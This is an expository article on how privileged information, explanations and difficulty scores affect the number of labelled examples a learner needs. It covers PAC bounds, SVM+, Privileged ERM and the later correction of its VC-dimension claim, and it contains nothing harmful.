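# How far privileged information and explanations reduce the labelled examples a learner needs

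## Labelled examples, error rates and side information

In supervised learning, a program uses examples, each an input with its correct label, to choose a rule for labelling new inputs. The input might be a medical scan, and the label whether the scan shows a certain abnormality. Labels tend to cost more than inputs because somebody qualified has to supply each one, and much of learning theory is about how many a learner needs. The person who supplies the label could often supply more information. A radiologist could add the biopsy report, mark a case as borderline, or point to the shadow that settled the diagnosis. Side information is anything a learner receives during training beyond the inputs and their labels. Under some conditions it sharply reduces the number of labelled examples needed, but under others it has no effect.

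### How many labels are enough

The standard framework for counting labels is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner chooses a prediction rule from a set called the hypothesis class, using examples drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. It can compute a rule's training error, which is the fraction of training examples the rule mislabels, but not its true error, which is the probability that the rule mislabels a fresh example from the distribution. Labelled sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffices for true error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the distribution. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative.

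The problem behaves very differently in the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors, and the agnostic case, where no such rule is assumed to exist. In the agnostic case, the learner only has to reach an error rate within ε of the lowest in the class.

A learner has to restrict the rules it considers. The no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) shows that for any learner that sees n examples from a domain of more than 2n inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Choosing a hypothesis class is therefore already a form of prior knowledge, and side information adds to it during training.

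For a finite class H in the realizable case, a short argument gives a number of labelled examples that is enough. A rule is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1−ε, so it gets all n right with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all n examples right is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = log(|H|/δ)/ε, where log is the natural logarithm.

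Infinite classes need another measure of size. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can shatter. For example, one infinite class contains all the rules that give the label 1 to numbers inside an interval and 0 to all others. An interval can cover both of the points 1 and 2, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters them. No interval can cover the outer two of three points without covering the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

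In the realizable case, a learner needs about d/ε examples to reach error ε on a class of VC dimension d. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a construction that shows why. It takes d+1 shattered points, gives one of them probability 1−4ε, and divides the remaining 4ε equally among the other d. Because the class shatters the points, a learner can't infer the labels of unseen rare points from those it has seen. If it has missed more than half of the rare points, it can only guess their labels, and its expected error exceeds ε. Seeing half of them takes at least d/2 draws of rare points, which come up with probability 4ε, so the learner needs roughly d/(8ε) examples. For decades the best upper bounds exceeded the lower bounds by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the gap with a majority vote over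 rules trained on overlapping subsets of the data. The number of examples needed is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

The agnostic case needs about d/ε² examples. Even the best rule makes errors here, so the learner can no longer discard a rule after one mistake and has to compare error frequencies. Suppose there are d points, and each point's label is 1 with probability either ½+ε or ½−ε. The average of k labels at a point typically differs from the true probability by about 1/√k, so the learner needs about 1/ε² examples of each of the d points to tell which label is more likely. For a class of 1,024 rules with ε and δ both at 0.01, the finite-class formulas in *Understanding Machine Learning* give 1,154 examples in the realizable case and about 245,000 in the agnostic one.

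The same bounds also describe how error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. In the realizable case error shrinks like d/n, the fast rate, and in the agnostic case the excess error over the best rule shrinks like √(d/n), the slow rate. The distinction goes back to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, according to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), and rates in between are possible. According to Vapnik and Garg (2013), in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton lecture, a fast method needs roughly √m examples where a slow one needs m.

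How clean must the data be for the fast rate? Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled this with a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times

√(L\*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

where L\* is the error of the best rule in the class. When L\* is zero the first term vanishes and the fast rate remains. Leaving the confidence term aside, the two terms are equal when L\* is d/n, so with d = 10 and a best rule that errs 1% of the time, learning goes about as fast as in the realizable case for the first thousand examples and slows down after that. The constant in their theorem is 200 million. Bounds like this one describe how the required number grows, and nobody should use them to decide how many scans to label.

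The slow rate can occur even without random label noise, when no rule in the hypothesis class matches the true labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, in which labels follow a fixed function outside the class. If pairs of rules in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many points, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε². If no two rules disagree on more than K points, it grows like 1/ε, up to logarithms, with a factor that includes the cube root of K.

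### One feature out of 1,024

Suppose every input is a list of 1,024 yes-or-no features, each an independent fair coin flip, and the label always equals one of them. The learner knows this but does not know which feature it is, so its class has 1,024 rules, one for each feature. The VC dimension is 10, because there are ten inputs for which the 1,024 features give all 2^10 possible labellings, and a class of 1,024 rules cannot shatter more than ten points.

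A wrong feature matches the label of a random example half the time, so it matches the labels of all n examples with probability 1/2^n. On average, 1,023/2^n wrong features remain after n examples. That is about one after ten examples and 0.03 after 15, when the learner has about a 97% chance of having found the right feature.

If the teacher adds a truthful explanation to the first example, saying that the label is "yes" because feature 731 is "yes", the learner can identify the rule from that example alone. A method that relies only on yes-or-no labels needs at least ten of them to guarantee the answer, because each label carries at most one bit and picking one feature out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The explanation provides all ten bits at once, but the teacher has to know the true rule and share a vocabulary with the learner.

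According to *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016), a teacher who could supply the target function as a feature would need to give only two labelled examples for many algorithms, but would then have no reason to use machine learning. Real explanations usually give information that is relevant to the label but doesn't determine it, so they save fewer labelled examples.

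Teachers also make mistakes. Suppose this one names the wrong feature a fifth of the time, independently in each explanation. The value of a second explanation depends on which wrong features the teacher names. If each wrong name is a random pick from the other 1,023 features, two explanations agree on a wrong one only about 1 time in 26,000. If the wrong name is always the same decoy, both explanations are right 64% of the time and both name the decoy 4% of the time, so when two explanations agree, they are wrong nearly 6% of the time. If the teacher names the decoy more often than the right feature, further explanations make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

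The learner therefore has to assume something about the errors, and it is more useful to limit how often they repeat as well as how many there are. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) assume that the teacher errs on at most k examples, and that at most s of those share the same wrong feature. Their algorithm acts on a feature only after more than s examples have pointed to it. If the same limits apply to the 1,024 features, s+k+1 explanations are enough to identify the true one, because at least s+1 of them name it and no wrong feature is named more than s times. With three errors, the learner needs five explanations if no error repeats (s = 1) and seven if all three may name the same wrong feature (s = 3).

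Ordinary labels can do part of this work. Once the teacher has named a feature, the learner only has to check that candidate instead of eliminating 1,023 others. A wrong feature passes a check against five fresh labelled examples 1 time in 32. If the teacher errs a fifth of the time, a named feature that passes is therefore wrong with probability below 1%. The check is weak against plausible mistakes, because a wrong feature that agrees with the true one on 90% of inputs passes 59% of the time.

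These repairs depend on the simple structure of the example. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, proved that no general method can drive the average number of extra mistakes per round to zero when the teacher is fallible. Such a method exists only for some classes of teachers, and there may be none even when learning from a perfect teacher is easy.

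### Kinds of side information

A named feature is one of several kinds of side information, which require different things from the teacher. In learning using privileged information, the paradigm of Vapnik and Akshay Vashist, each training example comes with extra data that is unavailable to the finished rule. In Vapnik and Garg's example, the rule must sort proteins into families from their amino-acid sequences, while the training set also contains their three-dimensional structures. Bar Oz and colleagues illustrate a distinguishing feature with a learner that mistakes a horse for a zebra and is told that this animal, unlike the zebra it saw before, has no stripes.

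| Side information | Example | What the teacher must have |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged measurements | A protein's three-dimensional structure | The measurement, for training examples only |
| Difficulty | A score marking a scan as borderline | An estimate of how badly the best rule does on each example |
| Distinguishing features | "No stripes", for a horse taken for a zebra | A feature true of one example and false of another with a different label |
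| Constraints | The background of a photograph must not affect the prediction | Knowledge of what should and should not matter |
| Steps | The working between a problem and its answer | A correct procedure, written out |
| Critiques | A comment on where the learner's attempt went wrong | The ability to find faults in work that somebody else produced |

None of this contradicts the lower bound of d/ε, which applies to learners that see only inputs and labels. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) note in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that the classical theory based on VC dimension does not directly cover chain-of-thought supervision, because training examples show the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, but the steps are missing at test time. Side information may therefore let a learner use fewer labelled examples than the bound requires, but this has to be proved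 separately for each kind of side information.

### What there is to gain

PAC theory measures how many labelled examples a learner needs, but side information can also reduce the number of mistakes the learner makes along the way. Mistake bounds apply when examples arrive one at a time, in any order, and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. In the 1,024-feature problem, a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. With a truthful explanation after the first mistake, it makes at most one. A problem that requires few random examples can still allow an unlimited number of mistakes. Thresholds on the number line have VC dimension 1, and log(2/δ)/ε random examples are enough to learn them, but an opponent who always picks the next number from the interval that could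 still contain the threshold can force a mistake every time. Bar Oz and colleagues constructed a problem in which the number of mistakes is also unbounded with labels alone, but distinguishing features reduce it to one.

Side information may make a learning problem computationally feasible even when it saves hardly any labels. A formula that joins several AND-clauses with OR comes from a finite class once its size is fixed, so a moderate number of labels determines a good rule, but finding that rule can still take too long. Dasgupta and Sabato report that distinguishing features make it possible to learn some classes of such formulas that are computationally hard to learn from labels alone.

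Then there is the bill. Let a label cost 1 and an explanation κ. If n_L examples suffice with labels only and n_E suffice when each also carries an explanation, the explanations pay for themselves when

n_E(1+κ) < n_L.

Explanations are worth buying only if κ is below n_L/n_E − 1. In the 1,024-feature problem, one truthfully explained example replaces 15 labelled ones, so the explanation can cost up to 14 times as much as a label. If the teacher's errors mean that five explained examples are needed, the limit drops to twice the price of a label. Explaining one example and checking the named feature on five plain ones costs 6+κ, which is less than 15 if κ is below 9. If side information only halves the number of examples, it has to cost less than a label, which it sometimes does. Dasgupta and Sabato argue that asking people to highlight a telling word in a document is not very costly, because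 they have to read the document anyway. Although this argument isn't a measurement, it is a reason to expect a small κ for text.

Reducing the number of accurate labels can also require many more labels of another kind. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) concerns learners that have a few accurate "strong" labels and many cheap "weak" ones for a related task. In the typical case, n strong labels give the fast rate if the learner also has on the order of n² weak labels, or n⁴ if the weak labels are continuous. The weak task must also yield a representation that is useful for the strong one. For n = 1,000, the learner needs about a million discrete weak labels. At the slow rate, it would need about a million strong labels to reach a similar error, constants aside, so nearly the whole saving comes from weak labels being cheaper than strong ones.

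## Being told which examples are hard

In the agnostic case, a learner can't discard a rule after one mistake, because the example may be a hard one that even the best rule gets wrong. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed using privileged information to identify such examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting how a patient will be three weeks after an operation from what doctors know before it. The records of past patients also mention complications during surgery. If a patient with good prospects did badly after a complication, even a good rule would have predicted the outcome wrongly, so the learner should not change its rule to fit that case.

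### Slack variables and the oracle

The argument starts from the support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes, +1 and −1, with a hyperplane. For an input x it computes a score, w·x + b, and predicts the score's sign. Training aims for more than the right sign, because the label times the score should be at least 1. An example's slack, ξ, is the amount by which it falls short. An example with label +1 and score 0.7 has slack 0.3, so it is on the right side but too close to the boundary. With a score of −0.5 its slack is 1.5, and the SVM misclassifies it. The SVM minimises

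½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ,

where a small ‖w‖ means a wide gap between the classes and C is the price of slack.

Vapnik and Izmailov explain the slow rate by counting unknowns. If a hyperplane separates n training examples perfectly, the learner estimates only the N coordinates of w. Otherwise it also estimates n slacks, so it always has more unknowns than examples. They call this explanation a guess, and it is imprecise because w and b already determine every slack.

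Their oracle argument is firmer. Suppose a teacher reveals the slack ξᵢ⁰ that the best rule has on each training example. The learner then minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ⁰, so its slack can't exceed the best rule's on any training example. Vapnik and Izmailov state that the learner's error exceeds the best rule's by a term that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithms.

A finite class of rules with losses of 0 or 1 shows why. Here the oracle marks the training examples that the best rule gets wrong. The learner ignores those and chooses any rule that gets all the others right. If a rule's error exceeds the best rule's by more than ε, each random example has a chance above ε of being one that this rule gets wrong and the best rule gets right. Such an example rules it out, so the same number of examples is enough as in the realizable case. For 1,024 rules with ε and δ both at 0.01,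 the oracle reduces the requirement from about 245,000 examples to 1,154.

Vapnik illustrates the saving with 320 examples instead of 100,000. The smaller number is roughly the square root of the larger, so the comparison ignores constants and the VC dimension, d. Setting the slow rate √(d/m) equal to the fast rate d/n gives n = √(dm). If a learner needs m = 100,000 examples without the oracle, the oracle reduces that to 1,000 when d = 10, but only to 10,000 when d = 1,000.

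### SVM+

No real teacher knows the slacks. SVM+, the algorithm that Vapnik introduced in 2006, estimates them from the privileged information xᵢ\* with a correcting function, w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*, which takes the place of ξᵢ. It minimises

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w\*‖² + C Σᵢ (w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*)

subject, for every training example, to

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*) and w\*·xᵢ\* + b\* ≥ 0.

The first term favours a wide gap between the classes, as in an ordinary SVM. The second limits how sharply the estimated slack can vary with the privileged information, and a larger γ makes the limit stricter. The third penalises the total estimated slack, so the learner cannot freely allow slack on every example. The first constraint lets the prediction rule fall short of the required margin on an example only by as much as the correcting function allows. After training, the learner discards the correcting function.

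An ordinary SVM can give any example any slack. In SVM+, a correcting function computes each patient's slack from the surgical record, so patients with similar records must get similar slacks. The function does not take the label as input, so the privileged information alone has to indicate which labels are misleading.

In the best-known experiment, the learner had to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels, and the privileged information was a poetic description of each digit. Vapnik and Garg reproduce one that begins "Straightforward, very active, hard, very masculine with rather clear intention." According to *SVM+*, Gavrilov's 2012 slides on the 2009 paper, the experimenters turned each description into 21 numbers.

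The theory from 2009 left a gap in the case of a real teacher, where the bound on the learner's error has two parts. One shrinks like (h + h\*)/n, where h and h\* are the VC dimensions of the prediction rules and the correcting functions. The other depends on how quickly the learner finds a good correcting function. Vapnik and Izmailov note that in standard situations this happens at the slow rate, so SVM+ could replace one slow learning problem with another. They answered that a really intelligent teacher would choose privileged information that makes the correcting function easy to learn.

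### Privileged ERM and its three assumptions

In 2010, Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, worked out conditions under which the fast rate does follow. They analysed a simplified relative of SVM+ called Privileged ERM, short for empirical risk minimisation. It chooses a prediction rule h and a correcting function φ together, so as to minimise the total over the training examples of

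(1/C)·ℓ\*(φ(x\*), y) + [ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ\*(φ(x\*), y)]₊.

Here ℓ and ℓ\* are losses between 0 and 1, and [t]₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The first part charges for the loss that the correcting function admits to, at a discount of C. The second part charges the full price for any loss of the prediction rule beyond that. Admitting in advance that an example is hard is therefore cheaper than getting it wrong unannounced. (This C is a different constant from the one in SVM+.)

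Theorem 4.2 in their paper rests on three assumptions:

- **A feasible correcting function exists.** For at least one φ, some prediction rule never has a larger loss than φ on any possible example. Pechyony and Vapnik regard this as harmless, since without it the original constrained problem has no solution as the sample grows.
- **One feasible correcting function reproduces the best rule's losses exactly.** It must do so on every example that can occur, and not just on average.
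- **There is a gap.** Some correcting functions have lower error than the one that copies the best rule. Any pair of a prediction rule and such a function must break the constraint by at least a fixed amount A > 0 on average, or the learner could never rule the pair out. With losses of 0 or 1, this holds if every possible example has a probability above some fixed minimum.

Given these, and a large enough C, the learner's rule ĥ satisfies with probability at least 1−δ

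R(ĥ) ≤ R(h\*) + (CKD/n)·(V ln(n/(VD²)) + ln(1/δ)),

provided that n > VD². R is the expected loss, h\* is the best rule and K is an unspecified constant. V is the sum of the two VC dimensions, though the lemma that supplies this sum contains an error. D measures how hard it is to tell good pairs (h, φ) from the best one: the variance of the difference in loss between any pair and the best pair is at most D times the average difference. A pair that makes very different mistakes from the best one but has almost the same average loss forces D to be large, and the learner then needs many examples before the fast rate begins.

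When the second assumption fails, the same bound holds with R(h\*) replaced by R(φ′), the error of the correcting function that Privileged ERM would choose with unlimited data. The guarantee still tightens at the rate 1/n, but towards R(φ′) rather than the error of the best rule. If the best rule errs 23% of the time and φ′ has an error of 30%, the theorem never guarantees an error below 30%, however many examples the learner sees.

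The second assumption does not by itself save any labels. With losses of 0 or 1, φ has the same loss as the best rule on every example only if it always makes the same prediction as that rule. A teacher could make this possible by giving the learner a copy of x as the privileged information. The learner would gain nothing, because the correcting functions would also include an exact copy of every close rival of the best rule, and D would stay large. Useful privileged information has to make the best rule easy to express and its rivals hard to express.

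### Four points on a line

Pechyony and Vapnik built an example in which this happens. Each input is one of four points on a line, and each rule cuts the line once and gives one label to each side. The best rule errs with probability 1/4−2ε and its closest rival with probability 1/4+ε, for small ε. The following labels and probabilities reproduce these error rates.

| Point | Label | Probability | Probability if ε = 0.01 | Best rule predicts | Rival predicts |
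|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1/4+2ε | 0.27 | + | + |
| 2 | − | 1/4+ε | 0.26 | − | + |
| 3 | + | 1/4−2ε | 0.23 | − | + |
| 4 | − | 1/4−ε | 0.24 | − | − |

The two rules disagree on nearly half of all examples, but their error rates differ by only 3ε, so D is about 1/(6ε). The VC dimension is 2, so the ordinary fast-rate bound applies only with more than 2/(6ε)² = 1/(18ε²) examples, which is about 556 for ε = 0.01. A learner that only counts mistakes has to find out whether point 2 comes up more often than point 3. With ε = 0.01, it gets this wrong about a third of the time after 100 examples and about a sixth of the time after 556.

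The teacher now supplies a second coordinate that puts the points in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, and the correcting functions are again single cuts. A cut after point 1 errs only on point 3, just as the best rule does. No single cut errs only on point 2, as the rival does, because point 2 is now at the end, behind another negative point. Of the correcting functions that cover the rival's mistake, the one with the lowest error rate labels every point +. It also errs on point 4, so it is wrong half the time in total.

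At C = 2.6, the value Pechyony and Vapnik use, the best rule and its copy have an expected loss of 0.23/2.6, or 0.09. The rival's expected loss is at least 0.50/2.6, or 0.19, whichever partner it has. The gap is about 0.10 instead of 0.03, and it hardly changes as ε goes to zero. After 100 examples, Privileged ERM picks the rival less than 1% of the time. The theorem applies when n > 11.7, whatever the value of ε, but it does not guarantee any particular error after 12 examples because K is unspecified.

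The example proves that privileged information can change the rate, but it relies on a teacher who knows which mistake the rival makes and arranges the second coordinate to reveal it. A single threshold on that coordinate separates the labels perfectly.

### What the privileged information does to the training set

In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013) compared SVM+ with the weighted SVM, an older method that replaces the single penalty C with a separate penalty cᵢ for each example's slack. They proved that for any SVM+ solution there are weights with which a weighted SVM finds the same hyperplane. SVM+ therefore reduces all the privileged information to one non-negative weight per training example. They confirmed this in 100 runs on the 5s and 8s, where the two classifiers were identical once the weighted SVM used the same offset b.

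The weights also tend to be larger for hard examples than for easy ones, because the weighted average slack in an SVM+ solution is never below the unweighted average. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, describe SVM+ as concentrating on the easy examples, because a large estimated slack makes a hard example's constraint easy to satisfy. Both descriptions are correct, because SVM+ lets a hard example fall further short of the margin but on average still gives it at least as much influence on the boundary as an easy one.

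As a result, SVM+ cannot reproduce some useful weightings. Lapin and colleagues give three points on a line at 1, 2 and 3, with labels +, − and + and weights of 4, 6 and 2. The weighted SVM classifies the first two correctly and misclassifies the third, which has a slack of 4. The weighted average slack is 0.67, below the plain average of 1.33, so no privileged features would lead SVM+ to this solution. The restriction matters less when the sample has many easy points, because SVM+ can lower their weights without moving the boundary.

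If one number per example is enough, a teacher could supply it directly. Lapin and colleagues had three people rate 100 of the digits on a five-step scale from a clear 5 to a clear 8, collected 16 ratings of each digit, and turned the averages into weights. The ratings helped with small training sets, but the benefit faded as the sets grew. When they enlarged the training set ninefold by shifting each digit one pixel in every direction, training with the ratings never did worse than training without them, and it came fairly close to SVM+ with the poetic descriptions.

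### Controls without any privileged information

SVM+ may beat an ordinary SVM for reasons unrelated to what the teacher supplied, since it is a different algorithm with four settings to tune instead of two. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014) ask in the subtitle of *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+* whether the privileged information is really what helps. A good way to find out is to replace it with random features, which take the same form but contain no information about the examples.

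Random features could well change the result, as the optimisation problem shows. Suppose each training example comes with its own high-dimensional random vector of length 1, so that the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The correcting function can then produce any set of slacks, and ‖w\*‖² is close to the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. SVM+ becomes an ordinary SVM with an extra penalty on uneven slacks. On some data this will work better than an ordinary SVM, even though the random vectors contain no information from the teacher.

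A constant feature, by contrast, forces every example to have the same slack, and if no hyperplane separates the training data, the optimal solution is w = 0, which gives every example the same prediction. A fair control for SVM+ is therefore to shuffle the real privileged features among the examples, which keeps their flexibility but breaks their link to particular examples. Shuffling only within each class would test whether the features carry information about difficulty beyond the label.

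In *The Benefits of Modelling Slack Variables in SVMs*, Tang, Tiňo and colleagues ran another control, using SVM+ but giving its correcting function the ordinary inputs instead of privileged information. Combining the slacks this function modelled with the standard ones improved accuracy on new data and produced simpler models. Some of SVM+'s advantage over an SVM may therefore come from smoothing the slacks.

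The size of the training set can also leave out labelled examples used for tuning. The 2009 paper tested SVM+ on predicting whether a synthetic time series would rise or fall, with later values as the privileged information. *Ordering as privileged information* (Vacek, 2018) reports that SVM+ lowered the error from 5.2% to 4.8% with 100 training examples, but that the experimenters used another 500 labelled examples to choose the settings. Vacek could not reproduce the results of either SVM or SVM+, and suspected a difference in how the series was generated.

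### Images with attributes, boxes and text

Sharmanska and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They tuned every method by cross-validation within the training set and repeated every task 20 times with new splits of the data. Besides SVM+, they tested their own method, Margin Transfer. It first trains an SVM on the privileged information alone and records how far each example lies on the correct side of the boundary. It then trains on the images and requires each example to reach that distance instead of the usual distance of 1.

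The first set of tasks used photographs of ten kinds of animal, with 100 training images of each and a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs. The privileged information was a list of 85 attributes such as colour and body parts. The second set had 17 kinds of snake and six kinds of ball, and the privileged information was the part of the image inside a box around the object. In the third, captions or product descriptions accompanied the images. Finally, online workers sorted the images of eight of the animals from easiest to hardest, and the resulting scores were used directly as the distances in Margin Transfer. The averages below come from the paper's accuracy figures, and the changes are in percentage points relative to an ordinary SVM.

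| Privileged information | Tasks | Tasks where SVM+ beat SVM | Average change, SVM+ | Average change, Margin Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 45 | 27 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Bounding boxes | 23 | 19 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Text | 9 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Human difficulty scores | 28 | not tested | not tested | +0.1 |

With attributes, SVM+ won 27 of the 45 comparisons. If these were independent coin flips, it would win at least that many about 12% of the time. Margin Transfer won 32, which is less likely to be luck, but the gains were small. The boxes helped SVM+ much more, and its accuracy on rugby balls rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. An SVM that used only the contents of the boxes reached just 71.1% on that task, so privileged information can help even when it predicts the label less accurately than the ordinary input does.

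In the text experiments, on one pair of categories, religious and urban scenes, a classifier trained on captions was right 88.1% of the time and one trained on images 65.6%. SVM+, trained on the images with the captions as privileged information, reached 65.5%, so the captions did not help. Sharmanska and colleagues explain this with an extreme case. If the privileged information were the label itself, classifying from it would be trivial, but every example would look equally easy and the learner would find out nothing about which ones are hard. How well a teacher could do the task with the privileged information is therefore a poor guide to how much the learner will gain from it.

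All these tests compare accuracy at a fixed number of labels. A faster rate would make the accuracy gap change in a particular way as the training set grows, which can't be seen with only one training size per task. Some of the gains are real, but none resembles a reduction from 100,000 labelled examples to 320.

### How much the teacher already knows

When losses are 0 or 1, the oracle reveals the best rule's predictions, because a learner can work them out from the label and whether the best rule got it right. The oracle has in effect relabelled the training set with the best rule's answers. Slacks reveal even more, since a positive slack ξ on an example with label y means that the best rule's score there is exactly y(1−ξ). Each such example gives a linear equation in w and b. For images of 100 pixels, 101 of these equations are normally enough to solve for the best hyperplane without any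 statistics. Lapin and colleagues compute their weights from the probability of each label given the input, and they similarly remark that anyone with full access to those probabilities has already solved the classification problem.

A teacher can sometimes judge individual cases without being able to write down a rule, as when a radiologist notices that a scan is misleading. But the theory depends on which examples are hard for the best rule in the learner's class, and these may not be the ones a person finds hard. People recognise a digit just as easily when it moves one pixel to the left, but a classifier that works on raw pixels may not. Sharmanska and colleagues found that the workers' difficulty scores for the animals mostly correlated little with how hard the classifier found the same images, which may be why the scores helped so little.

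Vacek's experiments show how much the source of the difficulty information matters. The method makes the learner's scores follow a given ordering of the examples by difficulty. In the time-series task, the learner predicted which direction the series would move, and the examples were ordered by the size of the move. Direction and size together describe the whole move, and with 50 training examples the error fell from 11.7% to 4.5%. For the handwritten digits, the ordering came from human ratings collected by Lapin and colleagues, and with 80 training examples the error fell from 9.3% to 8.9%.

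## Limits set by the complexity and later absence of side information

SVM+ and Privileged ERM need labelled examples to learn the correcting function as well as the prediction rule, so rich privileged information can require more labels than it saves. The benefit must also carry over to a rule that predicts without this information, which is sometimes impossible.

### Two simple classes that combine into a complicated one

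The fast-rate theorem for Privileged ERM depends on V, the VC dimension of the losses that can be produced by pairing a prediction rule with a correcting function. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that V equals the sum of the VC dimensions of the two classes. Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, disproved this with three training examples.

They use losses of 0 or 1 and set the constant C to 1. The correcting function φ then works as a switch, and φ(x\*) = 1 tells the learner to leave the example out. A pair (h, φ) has a loss of 1 on an example if h mislabels it or φ leaves it out, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all three examples have the label 0, so that h errs wherever it predicts 1. Each class contains four functions, written here as their values on the three examples:

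- prediction rules: 000, 001, 100, 110
- correcting functions: 000, 001, 010, 101

Neither class shatters two examples. No prediction rule gives 01 on the first two, 11 on the first and third, or 11 on the last two. The correcting functions lack 11, 10 and 11 on the same pairs. Both classes therefore have VC dimension 1. But a pair's loss is 1 wherever either of its functions is 1, and the pairs produce all eight patterns:

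| Pattern of losses | Prediction rule | Correcting function |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 011 | 001 | 010 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 000 | 101 |
| 110 | 110 | 000 |
| 111 | 110 | 001 |

The combined class has VC dimension 3, not 2. Repeating the construction on d separate triples gives two classes of dimension d whose combination has dimension 3d. Sharoni and Sabato traced the mistake to two swapped quantifiers in the 2010 proof.

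If the prediction rules have VC dimension d and the correcting functions d\*, the corrected bound on the combined dimension is

4 log₂(4e)·(d + d\* + 1) ≈ 13.77(d + d\* + 1).

The proof puts the losses of both kinds of function into one class, which has VC dimension at most d + d\* + 1. A pair errs on the union of two sets from that class, and an older theorem shows that taking such unions multiplies the dimension by at most 13.77. For d = d\* = 1 this gives a bound of 41, which is far too high. A class of VC dimension 1 can label m points in at most m+1 ways, so the pairs produce at most (m+1)² patterns. On six points they produce at most 49 of the 64 possible patterns, so the combined dimension is at most 5.

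The 2010 theorem still holds, but with a worse constant. The losses of a pair depend only on where each of its functions errs, so the same counting works for other values of C, and V still grows at most in proportion to d + d\*. The example with four points on a line doesn't change, because only four points can occur in it and V is therefore at most 4, the sum that Pechyony and Vapnik used.

### When the correcting function costs too much

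Even with a small constant, V grows with d\*. Ignoring constants and the other factors in the theorem, the slow rate without privileged information is √(d/n) and the fast rate with it is (d + d\*)/n. The fast rate is smaller once n exceeds (d + d\*)²/d. With d = 10, this threshold is 40 examples if d\* is also 10, but about 102,000 if d\* is 1,000. Large values of d\* are realistic because the measurements made for training are often better than those available later. Sharoni and Sabato mention a classifier for low-resolution field images, with high-resolution scans of the training images as the privileged information.

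Does Privileged ERM have a better guarantee than ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) if nobody assumes anything about the distribution? For ordinary ERM with training error e, a standard bound on the true error is

e + √(e·F(d)) + F(d), where F(d) = (8d log(n+1) + 4 log(4/δ))/n.

Now suppose that Privileged ERM leaves out a fraction a of the training examples, and that a further fraction b are examples it keeps but misclassifies. Sharoni and Sabato's bound for it is

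a + b + √(a·F(d\*)) + √(b·F(dₐ)) + F(d\*) + F(dₐ).

Here dₐ is the VC dimension of a class in which a pair (h, φ) has a loss of 1 only if h errs on an example that φ keeps. dₐ is at least d + d\* − 2. The bound counts every example that φ leaves out as an error.

The sum a + b is never smaller than e, because ordinary ERM could choose the same rule, which at worst gets every left-out example wrong. Any advantage must therefore come from the square-root terms. In the ideal case, the correcting function leaves out exactly the examples that ordinary ERM gets wrong, so a = e and b = 0. The table below shows the bounds for this case with d = 10, a training error of 20%, 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the smallest possible dₐ.

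| Method | d\* | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | none | 25.3% |
| Privileged ERM | 2 | 23.1% |
| Privileged ERM | 10 | 26.9% |
| Privileged ERM | 30 | 33.8% |

Sharoni and Sabato prove that Privileged ERM can have the better bound only if d\* is at most about 2.25d. Their sufficient condition for the better bound requires d\* ≤ d and never holds in the realizable case.

The factor of 2.25 is generous. Since a + b is at least e, and F(d\*) + F(dₐ) exceeds F(d) when both dimensions are at least 2, the privileged bound can be lower only if √(e·F(d)) is larger than √(a·F(d\*)) + √(b·F(dₐ)). Squaring both sides shows that e·F(d) must exceed a·F(d\*) + b·F(dₐ). Because dₐ is at least d\*, this sum is at least (a + b)·F(d\*), which is at least e·F(d\*), so d\* must be smaller than d. If e is zero, as in the realizable case, the square-root term in the ordinary ERM bound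 is zero and the privileged bound is always worse.

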